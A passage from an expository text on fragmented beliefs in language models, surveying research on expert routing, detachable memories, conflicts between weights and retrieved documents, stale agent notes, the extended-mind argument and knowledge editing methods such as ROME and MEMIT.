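The router can also choose experts poorly. Yoon and colleagues took Qwen3-30B-A3B's own correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. For each token, they compared the eight experts the router selected in the last layer with 32 other sets of eight, measuring the probability that each set gave to the token that came next in the solution. The choice hardly mattered for most tokens, but about 7 percent were "fragile", meaning that the alternative sets gave the correct token an average probability of 50 percent or less. On these tokens, the router's set was the best of the 33 only 0.8 percent of the time. It gave the correct token an average probability of 40 percent, compared with 61 percent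 for the best set.

Part of that gap arises because the best of 33 selections, picked by someone who knows the answer, will usually beat one picked in advance. But picking at random would find the best selection about 3 percent of the time, so the router did no better than chance at finding it. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the training signal, which measures only the experts that processed the token and so contains no information about whether others would have done better. When they retrained only the last layer's router, which has less than 0.001 percent of the model's weights, the model's results on competition mathematics changed. This suggests that some errors come from routing rather than a lack of ability in the experts.

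The answer a network's best route would produce does not establish what the network believes. Each layer allows more than a trillion selections, so some selection may well favour almost any answer. A route that leads to "York" is weak evidence of a belief about York if no ordinary question ever takes it.

Different routes can also carry much the same information. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, studied models made by merging the weights of several specialised models. Merging changed the selected experts in 27 to 54 percent of the cases they examined. They passed the same representation through the old and new selections and compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for outputs that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The experts that had replaced each other produced nearly unrelated outputs,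 with average similarities below 0.1, but the combined outputs of the two selections had average similarities between 0.90 and 0.98. Experts common to both selections account for part of this similarity, but random selections with the same number of experts in common produced less similar outputs. Restoring the old selections did not reliably improve task results. Two questions can therefore use different experts and still depend on the same information, so a record of which experts a question used does not show the boundaries between fragments.

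### What detachable memories store and when they are read

Expert modules handle grammar and reasoning as well as facts. Several designs from 2026 try to move facts into a separate component, and they differ in what causes the network to read it.

In the simplest case, a fixed phrase triggers the lookup. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe Engram, a large table of vectors developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University. At each position in the text, the software takes the last two and the last three tokens, converts each sequence into row numbers with fixed formulas called hashes, and reads the vectors in those rows. Different phrases can land on the same row, so the software uses eight hashes for each sequence length to make it unlikely that two phrases share all their rows. The phrase "Princess of Wales" leads to the same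 rows whatever the text is about.

Engram looks up rows by the tokens in the text alone, so it reads the rows for a name only when that name appears. A question that names the office assistant's firm triggers this lookup, but a question about "the company that printed our brochure" doesn't. Later layers may work out which company the user means, but the network still can't fetch the rows for the company's name unless it writes the name down.

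Apple's design uses the topic of a question to choose which blocks of weights to attach to a small main model. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) sorted 3.2 billion training documents into 16 groups by similarity, then kept dividing each group into 16 smaller ones until they had four levels, with 65,536 groups at the lowest. Each group has its own block of weights, although the main experiments gave none to the lowest level. When a question arrives, the software finds the best-matching group at each level and attaches those groups' blocks to the main model. One version attaches 18 million weights from a bank of 4.6 billion to a model with 160 million.

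A block changes during training only when the network processes documents from its group, so the bank nearly fits the definition of a fragment. The fragments overlap, as Lewis's did, because neighbouring topics share higher-level blocks. If business reports and travel guides both mention the firm's head office, the network could store the location in two low-level blocks, and new business documents might update only one of them.

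A limited-memory language model keeps facts in an outside table and looks them up while writing. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) first uses other models to mark the factual phrases in the training text. The network learns to produce a special marker before each such phrase, but the training signal skips the phrase itself, so the network isn't directly trained to memorise it. The table stores each phrase as ordinary text, with the network's internal state at the marker as its key. When the network later produces a marker while writing, the software finds the key closest to its internal state at that point.

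An earlier version required each fact to have a subject, a relation and an object, and the network had to write out each query in words. Using the internal state instead lets the whole preceding text influence the search. The new method produced about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, compared with 145 million for the old one. Because every marked phrase becomes an entry, a fact that appears in several articles has several entries, and someone who corrects one still has to find the others.

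In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) train a second complete network to predict what a search through a large body of text would return. For each position in the training text, they find similar passages elsewhere, count how often each token came next, and train the second network to reproduce those frequencies. It then runs beside the main model and processes every token, so the system needs no lookup step when in use. The text is no longer available, so nobody can read or replace a particular fact in the memory.

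### How a memory's output joins the answer

Engram adds its vectors to the network's internal representation at two layers, after passing them through a gate. The gate is a number between 0 and 1:

α = σ(h · k / √d)

Here h is the current representation of the token, k is computed from the retrieved vectors, d is their length, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The network normalises h and k first. If the retrieved vectors fit the context poorly, α is close to 0 and the memory has little effect. The gate helps with phrases that have several meanings and with rows that different phrases share. But it tests whether a memory fits the context, not whether it is true, so an outdated entry about the firm could still fit a question about the firm.

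Apple's blocks add units to the feed-forward layers without a separate gate of this kind, so the sum that retrieves facts in an ordinary layer has more terms. In a limited-memory model, the retrieved phrase enters the context as text, and the network continues writing from it much as it would from a document in its input.

Memory Decoder combines two finished predictions. If p_base(y) is the main model's probability for the next token y, and p_mem(y) is the memory's, the system uses

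p(y) = (1 − α) p_base(y) + α p_mem(y)

In an invented example, the main model gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.7 and "York" 0.1, while the memory gives "Leeds" 0.1 and "York" 0.8. With α = 0.5, the combined probabilities are 0.40 for "Leeds" and 0.45 for "York", so "York" is more likely. With α = 0.3, they are 0.52 and 0.31, so "Leeds" is more likely. Wei and colleagues choose α using a set of practice questions, where these are available, and keep it fixed. The memory therefore has the same weight for every fact, including those where the main model is more up to date.

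### Removing or replacing the memory

Each group of researchers tested its system with the memory disabled, blocked or replaced.

| Memory | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engram | Suppress its output | Factual tests keep 29–44% of the original performance, reading comprehension 81–93% |
| Apple's memory bank | Block the best-matching sixteenth | Accuracy on the atomic numbers of elements falls from 70% to 20% |
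| Co-LMLM, 360 million weights | Prevent lookups | The score on trivia questions falls from 31.4 to 6.0, and on completing factual statements from 47.4 to 27.4 |
| Memory Decoder, biology | Replace it with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text | The biology score falls from 23.2 to 13.0, compared with 5.4 for no added model |

The Engram result suggests that the network depends on the table for facts and on attention for understanding a passage it is given. Cheng and colleagues warn that removing the table may cause other damage too, because the network never ran without it in training. A network can also store facts without such a table. A mixture of experts with the same total number of weights and no table scored 48.8 on the trivia test, close to the 50.7 of the version with Engram. When the table was present, training stored knowledge there that the experts could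 otherwise have held.

To control for the benefit of having more weights, Pouransari and colleagues trained one "generic" block of the same size and attached it to every question. The smallest model had 35.7 percent accuracy on tests of specific knowledge with the generic block and 40.3 percent with blocks chosen by topic. With blocks from the wrong topic, performance was about the same as with no memory, or slightly better. A wrong block therefore seems to lack the relevant information more often than it contradicts the main model. The large drop on atomic numbers suggests that the main model had few spare copies of what the blocked part contained, although blocking a sixteenth of a bank is a much larger intervention than switching off 20 experts.

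The trivia result for Co-LMLM is weak evidence that its training kept facts out of the weights, because an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same Wikipedia text, also knew little and scored only 7.5. The test of completing factual statements is more useful, because the ordinary model scored 46.3. Co-LMLM scored 27.4 without lookups, so its training had kept many facts out of the weights, but not all of them. Some facts must therefore be in both the table and the weights, and changing the table would not change the copy in the weights.

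Feldman and colleagues also tested deletion on a benchmark of invented facts. After they removed the entries, a statistical test could not distinguish the system's answers about those facts from those of a system that had never received them, and its other abilities did not suffer. Deletion could work less well for facts that the weights have partly absorbed. The network also sometimes fails to use the table, even when it is complete. Forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points, so the network had often answered without consulting an entry that would have helped. In a test on less well-known subjects, most of the remaining errors came from retrieving the wrong entry, and very few came from misusing the right one.

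Replacing Memory Decoder's memory with an ordinary model separates the benefit of adding a second model from the benefit of the memory's special training. Adding any second model trained on biology text helped, but the special training helped more. In law the difference was smaller, and the main model scored 26.9 alone, 29.1 with an ordinary second model and 30.8 with the memory. The same main model can switch between biology, law and finance memories without retraining. Because the developers freeze the main model's weights, removing the memory restores its earlier predictions exactly. The main model's own answer is therefore still present when the memory is attached, but the memory outweighs it.

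### A new entry beside an old answer

Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Memories*, combine trained memories with a store that anyone can write to. Their system has a frozen language model and two small memory networks, both trained to imitate a search through text. One reads the frozen model's internal representations, and the other reads the tokens directly. A router gives each of the three sources a weight πₘ for every token, based on how uncertain the frozen model is and how much the memories disagree with it. Together they form what the paper calls the core:

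p_core(y) = Σ πₘ pₘ(y)

The writable store contains questions paired with answers. When a user asks something, the software finds the stored question that resembles it most. There is always a closest match, even if it has nothing to do with the user's question, so a gate has to accept or reject the entry. The gate estimates the probability that the stored answer is correct from five signals, including how closely the questions match, how far the entry is ahead of the next best one, and how probable the core finds the first token of the stored answer. The final prediction is

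p(y) = (1 − α) p_core(y) + α p_store(y), with α = dλ

The value of d is 1 if the gate accepts the entry and 0 if it rejects it, and λ is 0.8. The store assigns all its probability to the next token of the stored answer. In this example, an administrator has written the entry "Where is the firm's head office? York". The table uses invented probabilities and treats each city as one token.

| Source | Router weight | "Leeds" | "York" |
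|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Memory that reads representations | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Memory that reads tokens | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Core | | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Final prediction, entry accepted | | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Final prediction, entry rejected | | 0.61 | 0.15 |

If the gate accepts the entry, the probability of "York" is 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.83. Because λ is more than 0.5, a system that picks the most probable token always outputs an accepted answer. If the gate rejects the entry, α is 0 and the final prediction is the same as the core's. The assistant then answers "Leeds" with the same confidence as before anyone wrote the correction. The York entry stays in the store, and the weights that produce "Leeds" are unchanged.

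The researchers tested the store with two language models. For each model, they collected 200 questions that the system answered wrongly and added the correct answers to the store. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 0.5 percent to 100 percent with Llama 3.1 8B and to 99.5 percent with Mistral 7B. The researchers also asked each system 200 other questions that it had already answered correctly, without adding those answers to the store. Only one of these 400 answers changed because of an unrelated entry. The system had correctly dated the film *Call Me by Your Name* to 2017 but now gave a date in May 2018.

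Lu and colleagues tested the new facts with the same questions they had used to write them. The near-perfect score therefore measures whether the system can read back an entry, and is little evidence that it can use the fact for other purposes. A question about which city to travel to for a meeting at the firm is worded differently and may also require an inference. If the closest entry doesn't match well enough, the gate will reject it and the answer will again come from the core. Like the side memories other researchers have built for edits, the store can correct an answer while leaving the underlying information uncorrected.

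How the system combines its sources can matter as much as what they contain. In another experiment, the researchers made the same store a fourth source for the router to weigh, instead of giving it a separate gate. The store then raised scores on three sets of questions by only about 1 point, compared with about 8 points when it had its own gate, even though its entries were identical in both versions. The router had learned its weights while the store was empty or nearly so, and it kept giving the store little weight after people had filled it.

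## Conflicts between weights, retrieved documents and saved notes

The designers of an attached memory choose the formula that combines its output with the network's. Most assistants have no such formula for retrieved documents and saved notes. Their software puts these into the model's input as text, and the network's computation determines whether the answer follows the text or the weights.

### Where disagreement enters

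Retrieval-augmented generation copies the passages that best match a question into the model's input. The software first cuts the documents into passages and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages on similar subjects. It then converts the question q in the same way and picks the k passages with the closest vectors. *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) writes this set of passages as R(q) = {D₁, D₂, …, Dₖ}. The model generates an answer y with probability P(y | q, R(q)).

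The model uses its weights to compute that probability, so at this step the York letterhead conflicts with the "Leeds" that the network learned in training. Conflicts can also arise earlier, when the software picks the passages. Similarity measures whether a passage is about the firm's address, not whether the address is current, so the k passages may include both an old letterhead and a new one. Saved notes can disagree too, because an assistant that keeps them for months will eventually hold several versions of the same fact.

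Some systems check for conflicts before the model answers. *ConflictRAG* (2026) compares every pair of retrieved passages, and a small classifier labels each pair as a factual conflict, a temporal conflict, a difference of opinion or no conflict. If the classifier is less than 70 percent confident in its conflict detection, a language model decides instead. When the passages contradict the model's own answer, the system follows the passages. This works well when the model's information is out of date, such as a firm's old address, but badly when a retrieved document is forged. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) rejects such fixed rules. Its method keeps both sources in the answer, attaches a learned confidence to each fact the model states, and represents the user's trust in the documents as an explicit prior probability.

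### How a document can suppress a stored fact

In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models that accept both text and images false statements about celebrities, buildings and artworks, and kept only the cases in which a model knew the true answer. They found that the models did not settle the conflict by weighing the answer they recalled against the one they read, as one might expect a network to do after recalling "Leeds" and reading "York".

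Normally, the feed-forward layers add stored facts at the tokens of a name. When the researchers blocked attention from the name to the false statement, the models moved sharply back towards the stored answer. Most of this shift disappeared when the researchers repeated the block but restored the feed-forward outputs from the unblocked run. Attention to the statement had therefore been stopping the feed-forward layers from recalling the fact.

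When a picture replaced the name, the network took longer to identify the subject, and the suppression came too late. Gemma 3 12B gave the stored country for 2 percent of buildings named in the prompt and 83 percent of those shown in a picture. The larger Gemma 3 27B had almost no gap, but the larger Qwen and Ministral models still had one.

If the office assistant works this way, a York letterhead in the context can keep the network from recalling "Leeds" at all. The stored fact stays in the weights and becomes available again once the letterhead is gone, which is closer to limited access than to a change of belief. However, the evidence for this mechanism comes from three fairly small models, and the roles of components inside a network may not be fixed. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) cites earlier work which found that attention heads that favour the context can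 switch to favouring memory when the conflict changes slightly.

### Which source wins

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 facts, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and gave them a one-sentence document with a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of cases where each model followed the document. The last two columns come from a smaller test with 100 facts.

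| Model | Document shown with the question | Model had already given its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 85 | 100 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 84 | 100 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 96 | 100 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96 | 53 | 100 | 71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 73 | 100 | 51 |

The instruction mattered most. Once a model had committed to an answer, how well known the fact was also made a difference. GPT-5.5 then followed the document for 95 percent of the most obscure facts and 71 percent of the most famous. With no document, GPT-5.5 answered only 62 percent of the questions correctly and Claude 52 percent, so the document often replaced a wrong guess rather than knowledge.

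Small changes of wording can matter almost as much. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and asked for the capital. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often, but rephrasing the question changed how often a single model did so by up to 95 percentage points. The researchers conclude that a model's preference for memory or context is not stable. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, varied the wording of the false claim instead. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" influenced their 18 models more than most other forms did, and reports of what somebody's brother believes influenced them less. The assistant's train note is phrased as advice, which may give it more influence than a plain address would have.

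*Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that as the context grows, models rely more on knowledge in their weights that conflicts with it. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) found that reasoning models draw on the context less than other models do.

A user who reads "York" can't tell whether the model noticed any disagreement. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on questions in psychology, economics and health that every model reliably answered correctly. A language model then wrote a plausible document supporting a wrong answer. Except on one older test with obviously false claims, the models usually adopted the document's answer, and only about a third of their responses mentioned a conflict. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer.

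Responses that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer. In realistic writing tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. A letterhead with a new address is entirely plausible, so if the assistant didn't mention a conflict, that would be weak evidence that its stores agree.

### Reasoning with corrected facts

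A model that repeats "York" from a document may still fail to use it in a longer chain of reasoning. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with TRACK, a benchmark of 1,500 problems split equally among question answering, code and mathematics. One question is where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born, so a model that still takes Rishi Sunak to be prime minister starts from the wrong person. A coding problem may require a function that has replaced an older one.

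The researchers split each problem into the four or five facts needed to solve it and asked the model about each fact ten times. They counted a fact as unknown if the correct answer wasn't the most frequent response. They then gave the model each problem twice, once without the unknown facts and once with them in the prompt. Answer Pass measures whether the final answer is correct, Full Knowledge Entailment measures whether the reasoning contains every required fact, and Holistic Pass measures whether both are true. The table shows Holistic Pass, in percent, for both conditions.

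| Model | Question answering | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 12.5 → 13.1 | 18.7 → 18.1 | 34.8 → 33.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.5 → 83.6 | 17.4 → 18.3 | 48.3 → 49.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.3 → 77.7 | 27.2 → 27.8 | 68.8 → 70.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.9 → 70.8 | 35.9 → 36.8 | 79.3 → 86.4 |

Feng and colleagues report that supplying a model with correct facts can make its performance worse. The falls in this table are all within the margin of error, but other ways of supplying the facts produced clear falls. When Qwen3 8B had to break a problem into smaller questions and look up the facts in an external memory, its mathematics score fell from 68.8 to 49.5. When Qwen3 4B received the facts and reasoned at length, its score fell from 63.0 to 36.5, although its share of correct final answers rose from 74.1 to 87.5 percent in the same test. The model left some required facts out of its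 reasoning, so the fall reflects the strict measure's requirement to include them as well as the model's ability.

Irrelevant facts caused more trouble. When the prompt contained the facts missing from 500 different questions, Qwen3 1.7B fell from 83.6 to 22.2 on question answering, while GPT-4.1 mini stayed at 70.8. Models sometimes ignored a supplied fact, and one such error often made later steps wrong. Using every fact did not guarantee success. The reasoning model o4-mini included all the required facts in 77 percent of coding problems but passed only 41 percent on the combined measure.

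TRACK is weaker evidence about contradictory beliefs than about the use of new information. An "unknown" fact may be one on which the model always gives the same wrong answer, or one on which it has no settled answer. Only the first case is a conflict between the weights and the prompt.

### Shifts in stated belief and action

Text can also change a model's answers gradually, without anyone supplying a correction. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on an issue before and after a task. In the debate and persuasion tasks, the models discussed safety questions and moral dilemmas with another model for up to ten rounds. In the reading and research tasks, they read political material (up to 80,000 words in the reading task) and then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control.

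The researchers also measured actions by giving the models tools and noting which they chose. For instance, a model that supports veganism should pick a vegan restaurant. Each cell below gives the percentage of stated positions that changed, then the percentage of actions that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
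| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

The subjects differed, so the table doesn't establish that debate is more powerful than reading. Some of the smallest shifts could be ordinary variation between runs. Changing position on a moral dilemma after ten rounds of argument isn't necessarily a fault, since people also change their minds in response to argument.

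The mismatch between words and actions matters more for the unity of belief. After research, Grok 4 changed 11 percent of its stated positions but 25 percent of its actions. During persuasion, stated positions changed in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation continued. If the same information guided both, they should have changed more closely together, although the choice of tool also depends on the task and on what the model treats as safe.

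A new conversation starts from the old position, unless the assistant has saved its new conclusion in a note.

### How saved notes become stale

An agent's memory software usually has a language model pick out facts worth keeping from a conversation, stores them as short sentences with their vectors, and later retrieves the closest matches to a query. This procedure doesn't remove an old sentence when a new one arrives. Suppose an agent has stored "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". A question about Sagan's current team matches both about equally well. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested similarity search on 468 real facts that had changed in this way, and an outdated note ranked first 53 percent of the time.

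Sorting the top matches by date mostly fixes the order but leaves the old note beside the new one. Murshed measured the harm by comparing two methods that always returned the same current note first. One overwrote old versions of the note, while the other kept them and returned them below the current one. Qwen2.5 14B, a small model, answered correctly 98 percent of the time with the first method and 33 percent with the second. The larger GLM-4.6 scored 98 and 68 percent. The difference nearly vanished for both models when each note showed its year, which suggests that they could resolve the contradiction but needed dates that the notes had left out.

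Overwriting is difficult because the software must recognise that two notes concern the same fact. A method that looked for full names ranked a current note first for 97 percent of questions, but for only 17 percent when later notes used short forms such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. Murshed found other faults in working systems. Graphiti marks superseded notes as invalid, but its default search doesn't use the marks. When run with a small model, a method called ERASE sometimes deleted facts about people whom the new note didn't mention.

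Newer designs record a note's status. *TEPA* (2026) deactivates a memory once newer evidence supersedes it. *MoM* (2026) can store a conflict as unresolved instead of defaulting to the most recent note. The latest note isn't always the best one, and *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) tests whether software agents settle contradictions by an established order of authority and whether they update the places that depend on a changed fact.

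All these methods need some sign that a note is out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 cases with no explicit sign. In one, a user mentions cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. Three prompts follow: a direct question about whether the user still cycles to work, a request for a bicycle maintenance plan that assumes the user does, and a request for a commuting plan that mentions neither remark. The first three columns of results cover the easier cases, in which both remarks concern the same attribute, such as where the user lives. The last column covers all cases, including those like the broken leg.

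| System | Direct question | Question that assumes the old fact | Ordinary request | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 30% | 71% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% | 4% | 39% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 2% | 29% | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 53% | 1% | 24% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 91% | 78% | 32% | 68% |

The first three systems had the whole conversation history in their context, apart from any saved notes. Gemini could usually report that a fact was out of date when asked, but then relied on that fact when a question assumed it was still true. An access table for Gemini would need separate rows for these two kinds of question. The models tested date from early 2026, so current ones may do better. However, the tested models are newer and mostly stronger than those in TRACK, and they had similar difficulty acting on updated information.

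LightMem, an existing memory system, retrieved the new evidence for 78 percent of the direct questions and the questions that assumed the old fact. When the new evidence arrived, it found the corresponding old note in 61 percent of cases, but classified only 3 percent of those notes as needing an update. CUPMem, the researchers' prototype, checks whether old notes need updating when it saves new evidence. It also looks for older notes that the change might affect indirectly, and marks them as active, stale or unknown. This approach helped greatly with questions that assumed the old fact, but much less with ordinary requests.

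### Agents with separate notes

Two agents can run on the same weights and still disagree. Suppose a firm uses one assistant for sales and another for travel. The sales assistant reads the new letterhead and saves "York" as the firm's address, while the travel assistant keeps its note about Leeds. If they exchange messages, each receives the other's address as text. Whether it accepts that address depends on the wording, the instructions and whether it has already committed to an answer.

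Both agents could have the same records and still disagree, because they might save different notes. Murshed ran the memory system LangMem on the same stream of facts with each of two models deciding what to save. Qwen2.5 14B mostly kept current values and answered 83 percent of questions correctly from its own notes. GLM-4.6 merged old and new values into short histories, and Qwen answered only 61 percent correctly from those.

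### Otto's notebook

The index and the notes store information, but their contents are not necessarily part of what the system believes. *The Extended Mind* (Andy Clark and David Chalmers, 1998) gives the best-known argument that outside records can be part of what someone believes. In its example, Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he carries. He looks up the museum, reads "53rd Street", and goes there too.

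Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto's notebook does for him what memory does for Inga, so Otto also had the belief before he opened it. If a twin of Otto had mistakenly written "51st Street" in his notebook, the twin would believe the museum was on 51st Street, even if nothing inside their heads differed.

Clark and Chalmers don't count every record a person could consult as a belief. Otto rarely acts without checking his notebook when it is relevant, can get at its contents easily, and accepts what he reads without further thought. He also wrote each entry because he accepted it at the time, though Clark and Chalmers leave open whether this last condition is necessary.

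| Condition | Saved notes | Document index |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted whenever relevant | Yes, if they load automatically | Only when the assistant searches |
| Easily available | Yes, once loaded | Depends on the wording of the query |
| Accepted without further thought | Usually, unless instructions or earlier answers intervene | The same |
| Accepted in the past | Plausibly, if the assistant wrote them | Usually not, since other people filed the documents |

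On travel questions, the train note works like Otto's notebook, since it loads every time and the assistant acts on it. But it isn't loaded when a user asks for the address, whereas Otto would open the same notebook for either purpose. The letterhead is less like the notebook, because it may go unread among a million documents and the assistant had no part in putting it there. The assistant also accepts both less automatically than it seems to. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed Jeripity Venkata's documents 99 percent of the time by default, but 8 percent when told to use its own knowledge.

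Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pressed the main objection, that an object can affect someone's thinking without being part of it. On this view, Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and comes to believe "53rd Street" when he reads it. Clark and Chalmers answer that the extra step explains nothing, since one could equally describe Inga as consulting her memory. But the assistant does have such a step, which engineers can observe when the software copies the note into the context, where the network may accept or ignore it.

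Daniel Weiskopf raised a related objection in *Patrolling the Mind's Boundaries* (2008). Notebook entries, unlike ordinary beliefs, don't adjust when related beliefs change. If Inga learns that the museum has moved, her expectations about the journey change with little effort, while Otto has to find and rewrite each affected entry. The train note has the same problem, since it still reads "Leeds" long after the letterhead arrived.

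But Weiskopf's test, applied strictly, would exclude much more than notes. Lewis's beliefs about the street and the railway didn't adjust to each other either, and a network that has learned two facts separately may fail to combine them. Anyone who accepts that beliefs can be fragmented needs another reason to exclude the train note from the assistant's beliefs. Including it still wouldn't unify those beliefs, because the note would be one more fragment, accessed under its own conditions and going out of date in its own way.

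## What happens to other beliefs when one fact is edited

Knowledge editing changes a trained model's answers about a chosen fact without retraining the whole model. Developers use it to correct errors and outdated information, but it can also test whether a model's beliefs are unified. If they are, editing one fact should also change the answers that depend on it and leave the rest unchanged.

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), Hase, Kozareva and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment on models with about 100 million weights. They changed one belief at a time and drew a "belief graph" with an arrow from each belief to the others that changed as a result. Many of the arrows linked beliefs with no sensible connection. Some beliefs affected a large share of all the others, and the answers most likely to change were already wrong. Changes that spread to unrelated subjects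 are no better evidence of unified beliefs than changes that don't spread at all.

### Writing a fact into the weights

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-weight model, recalls a fact. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the tokens of the name so that the model lost the answer "Seattle", and then restored one internal state at a time. Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network.

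Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats a weight matrix W in one of these layers as a table that turns keys into values, so that Wk = v. Suppose an engineer wants the office assistant's network to place the firm's head office in York. The key k* is the layer's activity at the last token of the firm's name, averaged over texts that put different random words before the name. An optimisation procedure then searches for a new value v* that makes the network answer "York", with a penalty for changing how it completes "The firm is a". Finally, ROME adds a correction to the matrix:

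W′ = W + u wᵀ

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains the name of the method: the added matrix has rank one, which means that it is the product of a single column u and a single row wᵀ. Meng and colleagues set w = C⁻¹k*, where C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and u = (v* − Wk*) / (wᵀk*). Multiplying out gives W′k* = v*, as intended. For any other key k, the result is

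W′k = Wk + (v* − Wk*) · (wᵀk / wᵀk*)

Every key therefore receives the same change, multiplied by the fraction on the right. The firm's name produces nearly the same key when the question is reworded, so the fraction is close to 1 and the reworded question also gets the new answer. If another firm's name gave a fraction of 0.01, for example, its entry would hardly change.

The formula also shows that the edit does not carry over to questions that start from the city. The question "Which firms have their head office in York?" produces a key for York, but the edit was made for the firm's key. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) notes that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate processing for this reason. Training in one direction leaves the same gap, a finding known as the reversal curse.

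That paper introduced MEMIT, which writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several neighbouring layers. AlphaEdit, a later method in the same family, restricts the change to directions that the keys of other facts don't use, so the fraction for those keys is close to zero.

ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer for 99.8 percent of 10,000 edited facts, but its small side effects add up. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), researchers edited a model with 6 billion weights up to 2,000 times, one fact after another. With both ROME and MEMIT, the model's answers about neighbouring facts grew steadily worse. The model also lost some of the earlier edits, almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT.

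### Edits kept beside the model

Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the edit in a separate memory. They need a scope test to determine whether a stored edit applies to a question. In simplified form, the system uses the edit if the distance between the question and the edit is within a chosen limit, and otherwise uses the original model.

Three well-known side memories differ mainly in how they run this test. SERAC trains a classifier to match questions with stored edits and passes matching questions to a second, smaller model. GRACE stores the network's internal representation of an edited question along with a radius, and replaces a layer's output whenever a later representation falls within that radius. WISE copies some feed-forward weights, trains the edits into the copy, and compares the activity of the original and the copy to choose which to use.

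Such a system is fragmented by design, and its scope test is an access condition, like the gate in Mixture-of-Memories. How far the correction spreads depends on r, the limit on how much a question's wording can differ from the edit's. With a narrow limit, the assistant gives York as the firm's address but still recommends a hotel in Leeds to visitors. A wider limit may cover the hotel question, but also "Where was the head office ten years ago?", to which the right answer is still Leeds. That question is worded more like the edit than the hotel question is, so no single value of r gets both right. A scope test would have to identify which questions depend on the edited fact, which is the inference the side memory was supposed to make unnecessary.

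### The old fact under the edit

ROME and MEMIT change a model's weights, but Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that the old fact usually remains after the edit. In one of their examples, an edit makes a model say that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. The researchers looked for a mask, a fixed pattern of positions in the edited weight matrix, that would restore the original answer when they set the weights at those positions to zero. They trained a single mask on 3,000 edits. The training objective favored masks that restored the old answers, removed few weights, and kept the model's other predictions close to the original ones.

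They then tested each mask on edits of facts that were not used to train it. An edit counted as reversed if the model again gave the old answer a higher probability than the new one. Without a mask, between 0 and 7 percent of edits met this criterion.

| Method and model | Weights removed from the edited layer | Unseen edits reversed | Top prediction matches the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
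| ROME, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
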